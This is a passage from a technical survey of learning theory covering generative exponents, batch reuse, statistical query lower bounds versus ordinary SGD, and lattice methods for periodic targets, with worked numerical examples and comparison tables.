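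Applying a nonlinear function to the label reduces the number of examples further. Since $|z^3-3z|$ never exceeds 2 for $|z|\le2$, a label beyond ±0.82 can occur only if $|z|>2$, and it then has the same sign as $z$. The transformed label $t$ is the sign of the original label if that label is beyond ±0.82, and 0 otherwise. The average of $t\,x$ is $0.108\,w^*$. With about 3,900 examples, this signal is as large as the noise, and the estimated direction has an overlap of about 0.7 with $w^*$. The number of examples needed is proportional to $d$, rather than $d^2$ or $d^{1.5}$.

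### Using a batch twice

Ordinary gradient descent can apply such a transformation by accident if it uses the same examples more than once. In the first step for a ReLU neuron with a positive output weight, again with an output close to zero at the start, an example with label $y$ that activates the neuron adds a multiple of $y\,x$ to its weights. This changes the neuron's input on that example by the same multiple of $y\|x\|^2$, which is a large change even when the learning rate is small, because $\|x\|^2$ is about $d$. If $y$ is very negative, the change switches the neuron off for that example and removes the example from the second gradient, while examples with positive labels stay in. The second gradient thus weights examples by a nonlinear function of their labels. This can't happen with a fresh batch, because the first step didn't depend on the new labels.

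Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, tested this on the third Hermite polynomial with the squared loss, $d = 5{,}000$ and a batch of 15,000 examples. Two steps on the same batch gave a clear overlap with the hidden direction, while a network trained on a fresh batch at each step learned nothing. One-pass SGD would need about 25 million examples.

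Both methods failed on the fourth Hermite polynomial. This polynomial is even, so $z$ and $-z$ produce the same label, and no transformation of the label can correlate with $z$. Gradient descent therefore has no average pull towards either $w^*$ or $-w^*$ at the start.

Their theorem covers targets that depend on several hidden directions and batches proportional to $d$. After two steps, the hidden layer has a substantial overlap with every direction $v$ for which some polynomial of the label correlates with $\langle v,x\rangle$. If no transformation of the label reveals any direction, training cannot find one in any fixed number of steps. One-pass training is more limited because it has to learn directions in a suitable order. For the target $z_1 + z_1z_2$, it learns the first direction from the linear term, and once it has learned $z_1$, the second term is linear in $z_2$. For a target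 without this staircase structure, one-pass training needs many more examples. The theorem disproves a 2023 conjecture by Emmanuel Abbe and co-authors that reusing data could not beat the correlational rate.

The theorem holds in the limit of large $d$ and guarantees only some fixed overlap, which may be small. It also requires a smooth activation function, so it doesn't cover the ReLU experiments, though they show the same effect. Lee and co-authors proved a fuller result in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024), showing that a two-layer network that reuses batches can learn any polynomial of one hidden direction from about $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors.

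### Changing the loss

A different loss can have the same effect with fresh data. Take the linear model $g_\theta(x) = \langle\theta,x\rangle$ at $\theta = 0$, and again let $y = h_3(z)$. The gradient of the squared loss is $-\mathbb{E}[y\,x] = 0$, while the gradient of the absolute loss is $-\mathbb{E}[\text{sign}(y)\,x] = 0.44\,w^*$. With 1,000 dimensions, about 5,100 fresh examples make this signal as large as the noise, so one step finds the line on which $w^*$ lies. The step goes towards $-w^*$, but it is easy to find the correct sign by checking both against the data.

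Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024) studied gradient queries under general losses, for targets that depend on a few unknown input coordinates. They proved that gradients of the squared loss are as powerful as correlational queries, and that gradients of the absolute loss are as powerful as statistical queries in general. A limit proved for correlational queries therefore need not apply to gradient descent with another loss.

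### The generative exponent

If a learner may transform the label as it likes, the information exponent no longer measures how hard the target is. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, replaced it with the *generative exponent* $k^*$. This is the smallest $j\ge1$ for which

$$\zeta_j(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[h_j(z)\mid y\big]$$

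is not zero for essentially all labels $y$. In other words, it is the lowest degree at which the label carries any information about $z$. They proved that $k^*$ is also the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce, so it is never larger than $k$. For the label $y = z\xi$, where $\xi$ is independent Gaussian noise, the information exponent is infinite because $y$ averages to zero for every $z$. Squaring the label gives an average of $z^2$, and the generative exponent is 2.

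Every polynomial has a generative exponent of 1 or 2, and it is 2 exactly when the polynomial is even. The exponent is larger than 2 only if knowing the label never changes the average of $z$ or $z^2$. This holds for $y = z^2e^{-z^2}$. If the label is 0.2, for example, then $z^2$ is 0.26 with probability 68% and 2.54 with probability 32%, so its average is 1, just as it is without the label. The same is true for every other label, so $\zeta_2$ is zero everywhere. The odd-degree terms are also zero because the function is even. The average of $z^4$ does depend on the label. It is about 2.1 for this label and 3 overall, so $k^* = 4$. Damian and colleagues showed that smooth functions exist for every value of $k^*$.

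The query bound follows from the method for problems over distributions. The reference distribution has the same inputs and the same labels, but independent of each other. Relative to it, the data distributions for two directions with overlap $u$ have the correlation

$$\sum_{j\ge k^*}\lambda_j^2\,u^j, \qquad \lambda_j^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[\zeta_j(y)^2\big].$$

For random directions, $u$ is about $d^{-1/2}$, so the sum is about $d^{-k^*/2}$. An algorithm that makes polynomially many queries to VSTAT($m$) therefore needs $m$ to be at least on the order of $d^{k^*/2}$ to find the direction. Low-degree polynomial tests have the same limit. With unlimited computing time, a number of examples proportional to $d$ is always enough.

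The table compares the limits in 1,000 dimensions. It omits constants and, except for $k=2$, logarithmic factors. The last column is never below $d$ because every method needs at least $d$ examples.

| Target | $k$ | One-pass SGD | Correlational queries | $k^*$ | All statistical queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tanh(z)$ | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| $z^2$ | 2 | 7,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 1,000 |
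| $z^3-3z$ | 3 | 1,000,000 | 32,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| $z^4-6z^2+3$ | 4 | $10^9$ | 1,000,000 | 2 | 1,000 |
| $z^2e^{-z^2}$ | 4 | $10^9$ | 1,000,000 | 4 | 1,000,000 |

Damian and colleagues also gave an algorithm that matches the last column. It replaces each label $y$ with $\zeta_{k^*}(y)$. For even $k^*$, it then builds a matrix from each example, with expected value a multiple of $w^*w^{*\top}$, and averages these matrices. The leading eigenvector of the average is a first estimate of $w^*$, and a few more rounds of averaging refine it.

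The bound does not limit every efficient algorithm. If the labels are exact and the target is periodic, lattice methods can find some hidden directions from far fewer examples, much as Gaussian elimination does for parities. These methods fail when the labels contain noise. It is also unclear whether VSTAT($m$) corresponds to $m$ samples for finding the hidden direction. In a closely related tensor problem, query algorithms need $d$ times more samples to find the direction than to detect its presence. Damian and colleagues left open whether this also happens here. Their own algorithm does not need the extra samples, so any gap would come from the oracle.

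### Neural networks at the limit of the query bound

After 2024, a gap remained in the number of examples neural networks need to learn targets with $k^*$ of 3 or more. The method of Lee and co-authors needs about $d^{k^*-1}$ examples, while the query bound allows as few as $d^{k^*/2}$. For $k^*=4$ and $d=1{,}000$, these are about a billion and a million examples.

In 2025 Chen, Wu and colleagues closed this gap up to logarithmic factors. Their polynomial-time method for training a two-layer network works for every generative exponent. It combines gradients that depend nonlinearly on the label, which can come from a different loss or from reused batches, with weight perturbations designed to strengthen the signal. In their experiments with $y = z^2e^{-z^2}$, the number of examples needed grew roughly like $d^2$, as the theory predicts.

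If $w^*$ has only $s$ nonzero entries, with $s$ much smaller than $\sqrt d$, the method needs only about $s^{k^*}$ examples, again close to the limit for query algorithms. For 20 nonzero entries out of 10,000 and $k^*=4$, this is about 160,000 examples instead of 100 million, ignoring logarithmic factors. These results are for a training procedure designed for the problem, but plain mini-batch SGD with the squared loss and fresh data still needs at least about $d^{k^*-1}$ examples.

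Targets with many hidden directions can be hard for a different reason. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) considers sums of polynomials, each applied to its own direction. With a fixed number of directions, transforming the label leads to an algorithm that needs only about $d$ examples. If the number of directions grows like any fixed power of $d$, however small, statistical query algorithms can need a number of examples that grows like an arbitrarily high power of $d$, even though each polynomial has a generative exponent of at most 2. This is because the label mixes so many terms that no function of it isolates one.

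*A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that very noisy labels can open a large gap between the data needed to learn a target at all and the data an efficient algorithm needs, even for targets that look easy by the generative exponent. The same mechanism appears in networks with several hidden units, where an efficient algorithm may need far more data to tell the hidden directions apart.

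## Ordinary stochastic gradient descent without an oracle (2019–2026)

The query bounds assume an oracle whose errors can be adversarial, whereas the errors of single-example SGD on fresh data are random. This *gradient noise*, the gradient for one random example minus the population gradient, averages to zero. Its size and shape depend on the data and the current parameters, so it is usually larger in some directions than in others, and it changes during training. Some proofs replace the adversarial errors with Gaussian noise that is equally strong in every direction, but ordinary SGD doesn't have that kind of noise either.

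For several problems, statistical query bounds suggest that gradient methods need far more data than they actually do. Barzilai and Shamir collected such cases, added one of their own, and proved limits on SGD without assuming an oracle.

### Averaging random matrices

A query algorithm can estimate an average vector to within a fixed Euclidean distance without a finer tolerance in higher dimensions, because Kashin's representation spreads out the oracle's errors. Li, Nikolov and colleagues (2019), in *On Mean Estimation for General Norms with Statistical Queries*, proved that nothing similar works for matrices when the error is measured in the *operator norm*, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. To estimate the average of random $d\times d$ matrices with operator norm at most 1 to within $\varepsilon$, an algorithm with polynomially many queries needs a tolerance on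 the order of $\varepsilon/\sqrt d$, which corresponds to about $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples.

The hard case uses random signed permutation matrices, which have a single entry of $+1$ or $-1$ in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Two hidden lists of signs, $a$ and $b$, slightly bias the signs of these entries, so the average matrix is $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{d}\,ab^\top$. Each entry of the average is only $\pm\varepsilon/d$, but the entries follow a single pattern, so the average matrix maps $b$ to $\varepsilon a$. For any one query, the bias changes the answer by at most about $\varepsilon/\sqrt d$ for most choices of $a$ and $b$, so an oracle with that tolerance can answer as if there were no bias.

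A plain average of the samples needs far less data than the query bound suggests, because its errors have random signs and mostly cancel. The matrix Bernstein inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's inequality, shows that a number of samples proportional to $\log d$ is enough for any fixed error. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 95% confidence, it gives about 2,300 samples at $d = 1{,}000$ and about 3,700 at $d = 1{,}000{,}000$. The query bound, with its constant set to 1, gives 100,000 and 100 million for the same two dimensions.

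SGD can compute this average. Let the loss be minus the inner product of a weight matrix $W$ and the sample. The gradient for one example is then minus the sample itself. After $m$ steps from $W = 0$ with learning rate $1/m$, $W$ is therefore the average of $m$ samples.

### A hidden direction in noisy matrices

In the second case, the task is to find a hidden vector $v$ of length 1 from samples that are $d\times d$ matrices $vv^\top + \Xi$, where the entries of $\Xi$ are independent standard Gaussian noise. Dudeja and Hsu (2020), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Tensor PCA*, proved that an algorithm making polynomially many queries to VSTAT($t$) needs $t$ to be about $d^2$, as many samples as it would need if the average matrix had no structure. Standard methods need only about $d$ samples.

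Their explanation follows the first gradient step. The natural method averages the $m$ samples into a matrix $A$ and looks for the unit vector $w$ that maximises $\langle w, Aw\rangle$. At a random starting point the gradient is

$$2\langle v,w\rangle\,v + 2g,$$

where $g$ is noise. The overlap $\langle v,w\rangle$ is about $1/\sqrt d$, so the signal is weak. The noise has a total length of about $\sqrt{d/m}$, but it points in a random direction, so its component along $v$ is only about $1/\sqrt m$.

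With $d = 1{,}000$ and 100,000 samples, the signal is about 0.032. The noise has length 0.1, but the noise component along $v$ is only about 0.003. Moving $w$ to the direction of the gradient raises the overlap from about 0.03 to about 0.3, and later steps increase it further. An oracle with errors of the same length can direct them entirely against $v$ and cancel the signal. Preventing this requires $\sqrt{d/m}$ to be below $1/\sqrt d$, which means more than $d^2$ samples, or a million in this example.

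For many convex problems, an oracle with the accuracy of $m$ samples works as well as the samples themselves. This is no longer true for maximising $\langle w, Aw\rangle$, even though the problem is only mildly non-convex.

Here too, finding a hidden direction is harder than detecting it for query algorithms, but not for algorithms that use real samples. A single query for the sum of the diagonal entries detects the direction with accuracy equivalent to about $d$ samples. For three-way tables of numbers built from three different hidden directions, query algorithms need about $d^3$ samples, while a known polynomial-time method needs about $d^{1.5}$. At $d = 1{,}000$, that is a billion samples compared with about 32,000.

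Dudeja and Hsu conclude that their bounds are not evidence that the problem is computationally hard. They still consider the bounds useful for showing how much data an algorithm needs if it does not rely on the exact form of the sampling noise.

### Finding the bit that equals the label

Barzilai and Shamir's own example is simpler. The input is a list of $d$ random signs, the label is one of them, $y = x_i$, and the learner must find $i$. They treat a whole gradient as one query: the function $\phi(x,y)$ returns a vector of length at most 1, and the oracle may return any vector within Euclidean distance $\tau$ of the average. They prove that a learner needs at least

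$$\tfrac12\,\tau^2 d$$

such queries to find $i$ with a probability noticeably above 1/2. The proof is the argument for parities again, with the $d$ one-bit parities as candidates.

For a million bits and a tolerance of 0.1, the learner needs 5,000 queries. If each takes 100 fresh examples, the total is 500,000 examples, and it is the same for any other tolerance. But 30 examples are enough to find the bit with probability above 99.9%, because each wrong bit has about a one-in-a-billion chance of matching the label on all 30. Barzilai and Shamir cite a 2020 theorem by Amid and Warmuth that SGD on a simple, sparsely connected two-layer network finds the bit in a number of steps proportional to $\log d$.

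The natural query, $\phi(x,y) = yx/\sqrt d$, shows why the prediction was wrong. Its true average is $1/\sqrt d$ in position $i$ and 0 everywhere else, so its length is only 0.001 for a million bits. The average over 30 examples misses it by a vector of length about 0.18, 180 times as long. But that error is spread over a million positions, so the sample average is typically $0.18/\sqrt d$ in each wrong position, while in position $i$ it is exactly $1/\sqrt d$ because $yx_i$ is always 1. A Euclidean tolerance limits only the total length of the error, so the oracle may put all of it in position $i$ and erase the signal.

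An oracle like VSTAT does not fix this. VSTAT is more accurate for queries that are rarely true, and the natural version for vectors would allow an error of $\tau$ times the typical length of $\phi$. But $yx/\sqrt d$ has length 1 on every example, so the tolerance stays the same, and Barzilai and Shamir's proof applies to this oracle unchanged.

The problem is how this version measures errors. Kearns's original oracle gives a sensible answer here because a learner can ask for the average of $yx_j$ for each $j$ separately. That average is 1 for the right bit and 0 for the others, so a tolerance of 0.4 is enough to tell them apart, and one sample of about 220 examples is enough to answer all million queries. For the random matrices, however, the misleading bound applies to ordinary queries, whose answers are single numbers.

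In all three cases, the oracle's error can all fall on the one pattern that matters, while real noise spreads over many directions. The data needed falls by roughly a factor of $d$, from about $d$ to $\log d$ for the matrices and the hidden bit, and from $d^2$ to $d$ for the hidden direction.

### A random walk instead of an oracle

To prove limits on SGD itself, Barzilai and Shamir track the weights directly. The target depends on the input only through $p$ hidden directions. The network may have any architecture, as long as its first layer computes $q$ weighted sums of the $d$ inputs and the rest of the network sees only those sums. The *alignment* measures how much the first layer has learned about the hidden directions. It is the largest cosine between any linear combination of the first-layer weight vectors and any linear combination of the hidden directions, so it is 0 if the two sets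 are perpendicular and 1 if their spans share a direction.

A single neuron shows the idea. The gradient for the example $x_t$ is $a_tx_t$, where the number $a_t$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the weighted sum $\langle w,x_t\rangle$. After $T$ steps with learning rate $\gamma$, the weights are

$$w_T = w_0 - \gamma\sum_{t=1}^T a_t x_t.$$

If the $a_t$ were constants and the inputs Gaussian, the weights would follow a random walk with no preferred direction. Their alignment with a hidden direction would stay around $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.01 for $d = 10{,}000$, however long training lasted. In real training, $a_t$ depends on the label, and information about the target reaches the weights only through this dependence.

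Barzilai and Shamir prove that the picture still roughly holds under two conditions. The population gradient, which is the average of $a_tx_t$, must be close to zero, and a few unusual examples must not dominate the sum. The second condition matters because the component of the sum along a hidden direction grows at most like $a_{\max}\sqrt T$, where $a_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of $a_t$, while its total length grows at least like $a_{\text{typ}}\sqrt{Td}$, where $a_{\text{typ}}$ is the typical size. The alignment is then at most about

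$$\frac{a_{\max}}{a_{\text{typ}}\sqrt d} = \sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{d}}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{a_{\max}^2}{a_{\text{typ}}^2}.$$

For $q$ weighted sums, the *gradient condition number* $\kappa$ compares the largest possible squared gradient with the smallest average squared gradient in any direction at any step of the run.

The main theorem combines the two conditions. Let $\psi(r)$ be an upper bound on the length of the population gradient whenever the alignment is at most $r$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the alignment stays below

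$$r_0 = C\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,q\,p\,\log(Tdp/\delta)}{d}}$$

for every run of up to $T = 1/\psi(r_0)^2$ steps, where $C$ is a constant. The square comes from comparing signal and noise. Over $T$ steps the signal adds up to at most $T\psi$ and the noise along a hidden direction to about $\sqrt T$, so the noise is larger until $T$ reaches $1/\psi^2$.

The theorem has several assumptions:

- The inputs average zero, have no heavy tails in any direction, and have almost the same length every time. Gaussian inputs and uniformly random signs both qualify.
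- The initial first-layer weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance $1/d$, so they contain no information about the target.
- The derivative of the loss with respect to the weighted sums is bounded.
- Apart from constants and logarithms, $d$ is at least $\kappa^2q^2$ and the learning rate is at most $1/(\kappa^2\sqrt{qd})$.

The theorem covers batches of one example. Barzilai and Shamir expect that larger batches would reduce the number of steps but not the number of examples.

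The artificial networks that learn parities through SGD fall outside the theorem because the gradients of some of their neurons vanish completely at certain times, which makes $\kappa$ infinite. Nobody has shown whether $\kappa$ stays moderate for every standard network, and for deep networks the theorem has to assume that it does.

### The rate for one hidden direction

For Gaussian inputs and a target with information exponent $k$, the population gradient shrinks like $r^{k-1}$ as the alignment $r$ goes to zero. At the starting alignment of about $1/\sqrt d$, the main theorem therefore gives

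$$T \approx \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\right)^{-2(k-1)} = d^{\,k-1}$$

steps without noticeable progress, apart from logarithmic factors. If $k = 1$ this says nothing, and a variant of the theorem gives a number of steps proportional to $d$. The theorem requires bounded labels, so it covers targets such as $z^2e^{-z^2}$ but not, strictly, polynomials such as $z^3 - 3z$.

Ben Arous and colleagues' result for rescaled weights has the same rate but requires a learning rate of at most about $d^{-k/2}$. The new bound applies without the rescaling and allows learning rates up to about $1/\sqrt{dk}$. For $k = 3$ and $d = 10{,}000$, this raises the largest permitted learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to about 0.006, ignoring constants and logarithms.

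Correlational queries need only about $d^{k/2}$ examples in this problem, so here the query bound underestimates how many plain gradient descent needs. The bound can be too high because an oracle's errors are worse than natural noise, and too low because a query algorithm can use better queries than the plain gradient.

The result for two-layer networks allows any width polynomial in $d$. It uses the correlation loss $-y\hat y$ and a network whose output is the sum of its neurons, so the neurons do not affect one another's training and the proof can follow them one at a time. The published applications do not cover the squared loss, under which the neurons influence one another through the output. They also do not cover reused examples or losses that depend nonlinearly on the label, and either of these can beat the rate.

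For deep networks and several hidden directions, the bound becomes about $\big(d/(\kappa qpk)\big)^{k-1}$. If the target is a product of $p$ bounded functions that average zero, each applied to its own direction, the information exponent is $p$, so a product of five needs about $d^4$ steps. The bound holds only if the first layer is narrow. For an input with 150,000 numbers, as in a small colour photograph, the first layer can have at most about 390 units, even if $\kappa$ and all constants are 1. Photographs would also violate the assumption on the inputs, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

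Dudeja and Hsu (2022), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Tensor PCA and Related Problems via Communication Complexity*, also avoid the oracle, by limiting an algorithm's memory instead of its access to the data. They prove a trade-off between memory, the number of examples and the number of passes through them. As a result, gradient descent and similar methods must take more steps on tensor PCA when examples are scarce. The trade-off doesn't rule out polynomial-time algorithms.

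### Periodic targets

Shamir's proof for periodic targets relies on an oracle that hides the tiny gradient, so it left open what ordinary SGD does. Barzilai and Shamir settled the question for the target $\sin(\langle u,x\rangle)$, where $u$ is a hidden vector of length $\sqrt d$ and the inputs are Gaussian. In this case, for a single neuron,

$$\psi(r) = (1+\sqrt d)\,e^{-\frac d2(1-r^2)}.$$

At $d = 100$ and an alignment of 0.1, the population gradient is at most about $3.5\times10^{-21}$. A two-layer network trained on the correlation loss with a learning rate of at most $1/d$ provably makes only exponentially small progress during the first $e^{d^{1/3}}$ steps, which is about two billion steps for $d = 10{,}000$ and $10^{43}$ for $d = 1{,}000{,}000$. The result requires $d$ to be above an unspecified minimum. It holds for any width polynomial in $d$, even if every neuron computes a sine,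 as the target does.

The information needed to find the hidden direction is present in very few examples. Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm that learns $\cos(2\pi\langle w^*,x\rangle)$ from $d+1$ examples with exact labels. It works as follows:

1. The inverse cosine of a label gives the distance $z_i$ from $\langle w^*,x_i\rangle$ to the nearest integer. So $\langle w^*,x_i\rangle = s_iz_i + K_i$, where the sign $s_i$ and the integer $K_i$ are unknown.
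2. Any $d+1$ vectors in $d$ dimensions are linearly dependent, so the learner can calculate numbers $\lambda_i$, not all zero, for which $\sum_i\lambda_ix_i = 0$. It follows that $\sum_i\lambda_i(s_iz_i+K_i) = 0$. The unknown integers $s_i$ and $K_i$ therefore combine the known numbers $\lambda_iz_i$ and $\lambda_i$ into exactly zero.
3. The LLL algorithm, which Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász published in 1982, finds such combinations. It searches for short vectors in a *lattice*, a regular grid of points in many dimensions.
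4. Once the integers are known, the equations in step 1 are linear, and solving them gives $w^*$ up to its sign, which the cosine does not reveal.

In one dimension, let $w^* = 2.3$ and take the inputs $1$ and $\sqrt2$. The labels give the fractional parts of $2.3$ and $2.3\sqrt2 = 3.25269$, which are $z_1 = 0.3$ and $z_2 = 0.25269$. Because $\sqrt2\cdot1 - 1\cdot\sqrt2 = 0$, the known numbers are $\sqrt2 z_1 = 0.42426$, $\sqrt2 = 1.41421$, $-z_2 = -0.25269$ and $-1$. Multiplying them by the integers 1, 2, 1 and 3 and adding the results gives zero. The second integer is the whole part of $w^*$, so $w^* = 0.3 + 2 = 2.3$. This method fails when the labels have small errors, because other combinations of integers then come just as close to zero.

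The theorem therefore allows errors of at most about $e^{-d^3}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, labels must be correct to about 430,000 decimal places when $d = 100$. According to *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021), all LLL-based methods for statistical problems known at the time were similarly sensitive to small errors.

Song and colleagues also proved that if the labels have errors of size $1/d^C$ for some constant $C$, and $w^*$ has a length of at least $2\sqrt d$, no polynomial-time algorithm can do noticeably better than a constant prediction, unless quantum computers can efficiently find nearly shortest vectors in any lattice. Cryptographers believe they cannot, and base encryption schemes on that assumption. With unlimited computing time, a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$ is enough to solve the problem, even if the errors are a small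 constant.

| Learner | Result on periodic targets with exact labels | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with worst-case errors | Fails | Even tiny errors are enough |
| Lattice reduction | Learns from $d+1$ examples | Labels correct to about $d^3$ digits |
| Single-example SGD, two-layer network | No progress for $e^{d^{1/3}}$ steps | Correlation loss, small learning rate, random initial weights |

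Song and colleagues cite a 2017 result that extends the first row to statistical queries, though it cannot cover contrived queries that identify a target from its exact labels.

The oracle bound correctly predicted the behaviour of ordinary SGD here, although its proof did not apply. The earlier cases suggest why, since learning with natural noise took about $d$ times fewer examples than learning with noise chosen by an opponent. A factor of $d$ makes no difference when the gradient is exponentially small.

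### Learning under every distribution

The gap between query results and ordinary training also affects positive results, since a network that imitates a query algorithm may be artificial. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, October 2026) addressed a case of this kind, which came from an open question published by the Conference on Learning Theory. The question was whether training a natural network that learns a class under every input distribution always takes time at least proportional to the class's *dimension complexity*. This is the smallest number of fixed features with which linear classifiers can represent every function in the class.

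Earlier in 2026, Patel had found a statistical query algorithm that does better on a class of functions whose input is $M$ blocks of $M^2$ bits each. Each function is an "or" of $M$ conjunctions, one per block. The algorithm takes time $2^{M^{2/3}}$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, while the dimension complexity is at least $2^{cM}$ for a constant $c > 0$. Patel's result left the question about networks open, because the connection between statistical queries and SGD is heuristic, according to Barzilai.

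His answer is a two-layer ReLU network trained in two stages. The first stage moves the hidden weights one step in the direction set by the signs of their gradient entries. While computing this gradient, the method adds separate random noise to every neuron's bias for every example, which switches some neurons on for only a few examples with positive labels. After the step, the output of such a neuron counts how many features of a new input were absent from all of those examples. The second stage uses single-example SGD to train only the output weights, which combine these counts into approximate conjunctions.

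The network learns the class under every distribution in about the same time as Patel's algorithm, so the answer to the open question is no. This is consistent with Karchmer and Malach's theorem on random features, because that theorem concerns approximating most functions in a class, while dimension complexity requires the correct label for every function on every input. The network's advantage over fixed features appears only for very large inputs. With an error of 0.1 and every unspecified constant set to 1, the bound on the network's training time falls below the bound on the number of fixed features only when $M$ exceeds about 300 million.
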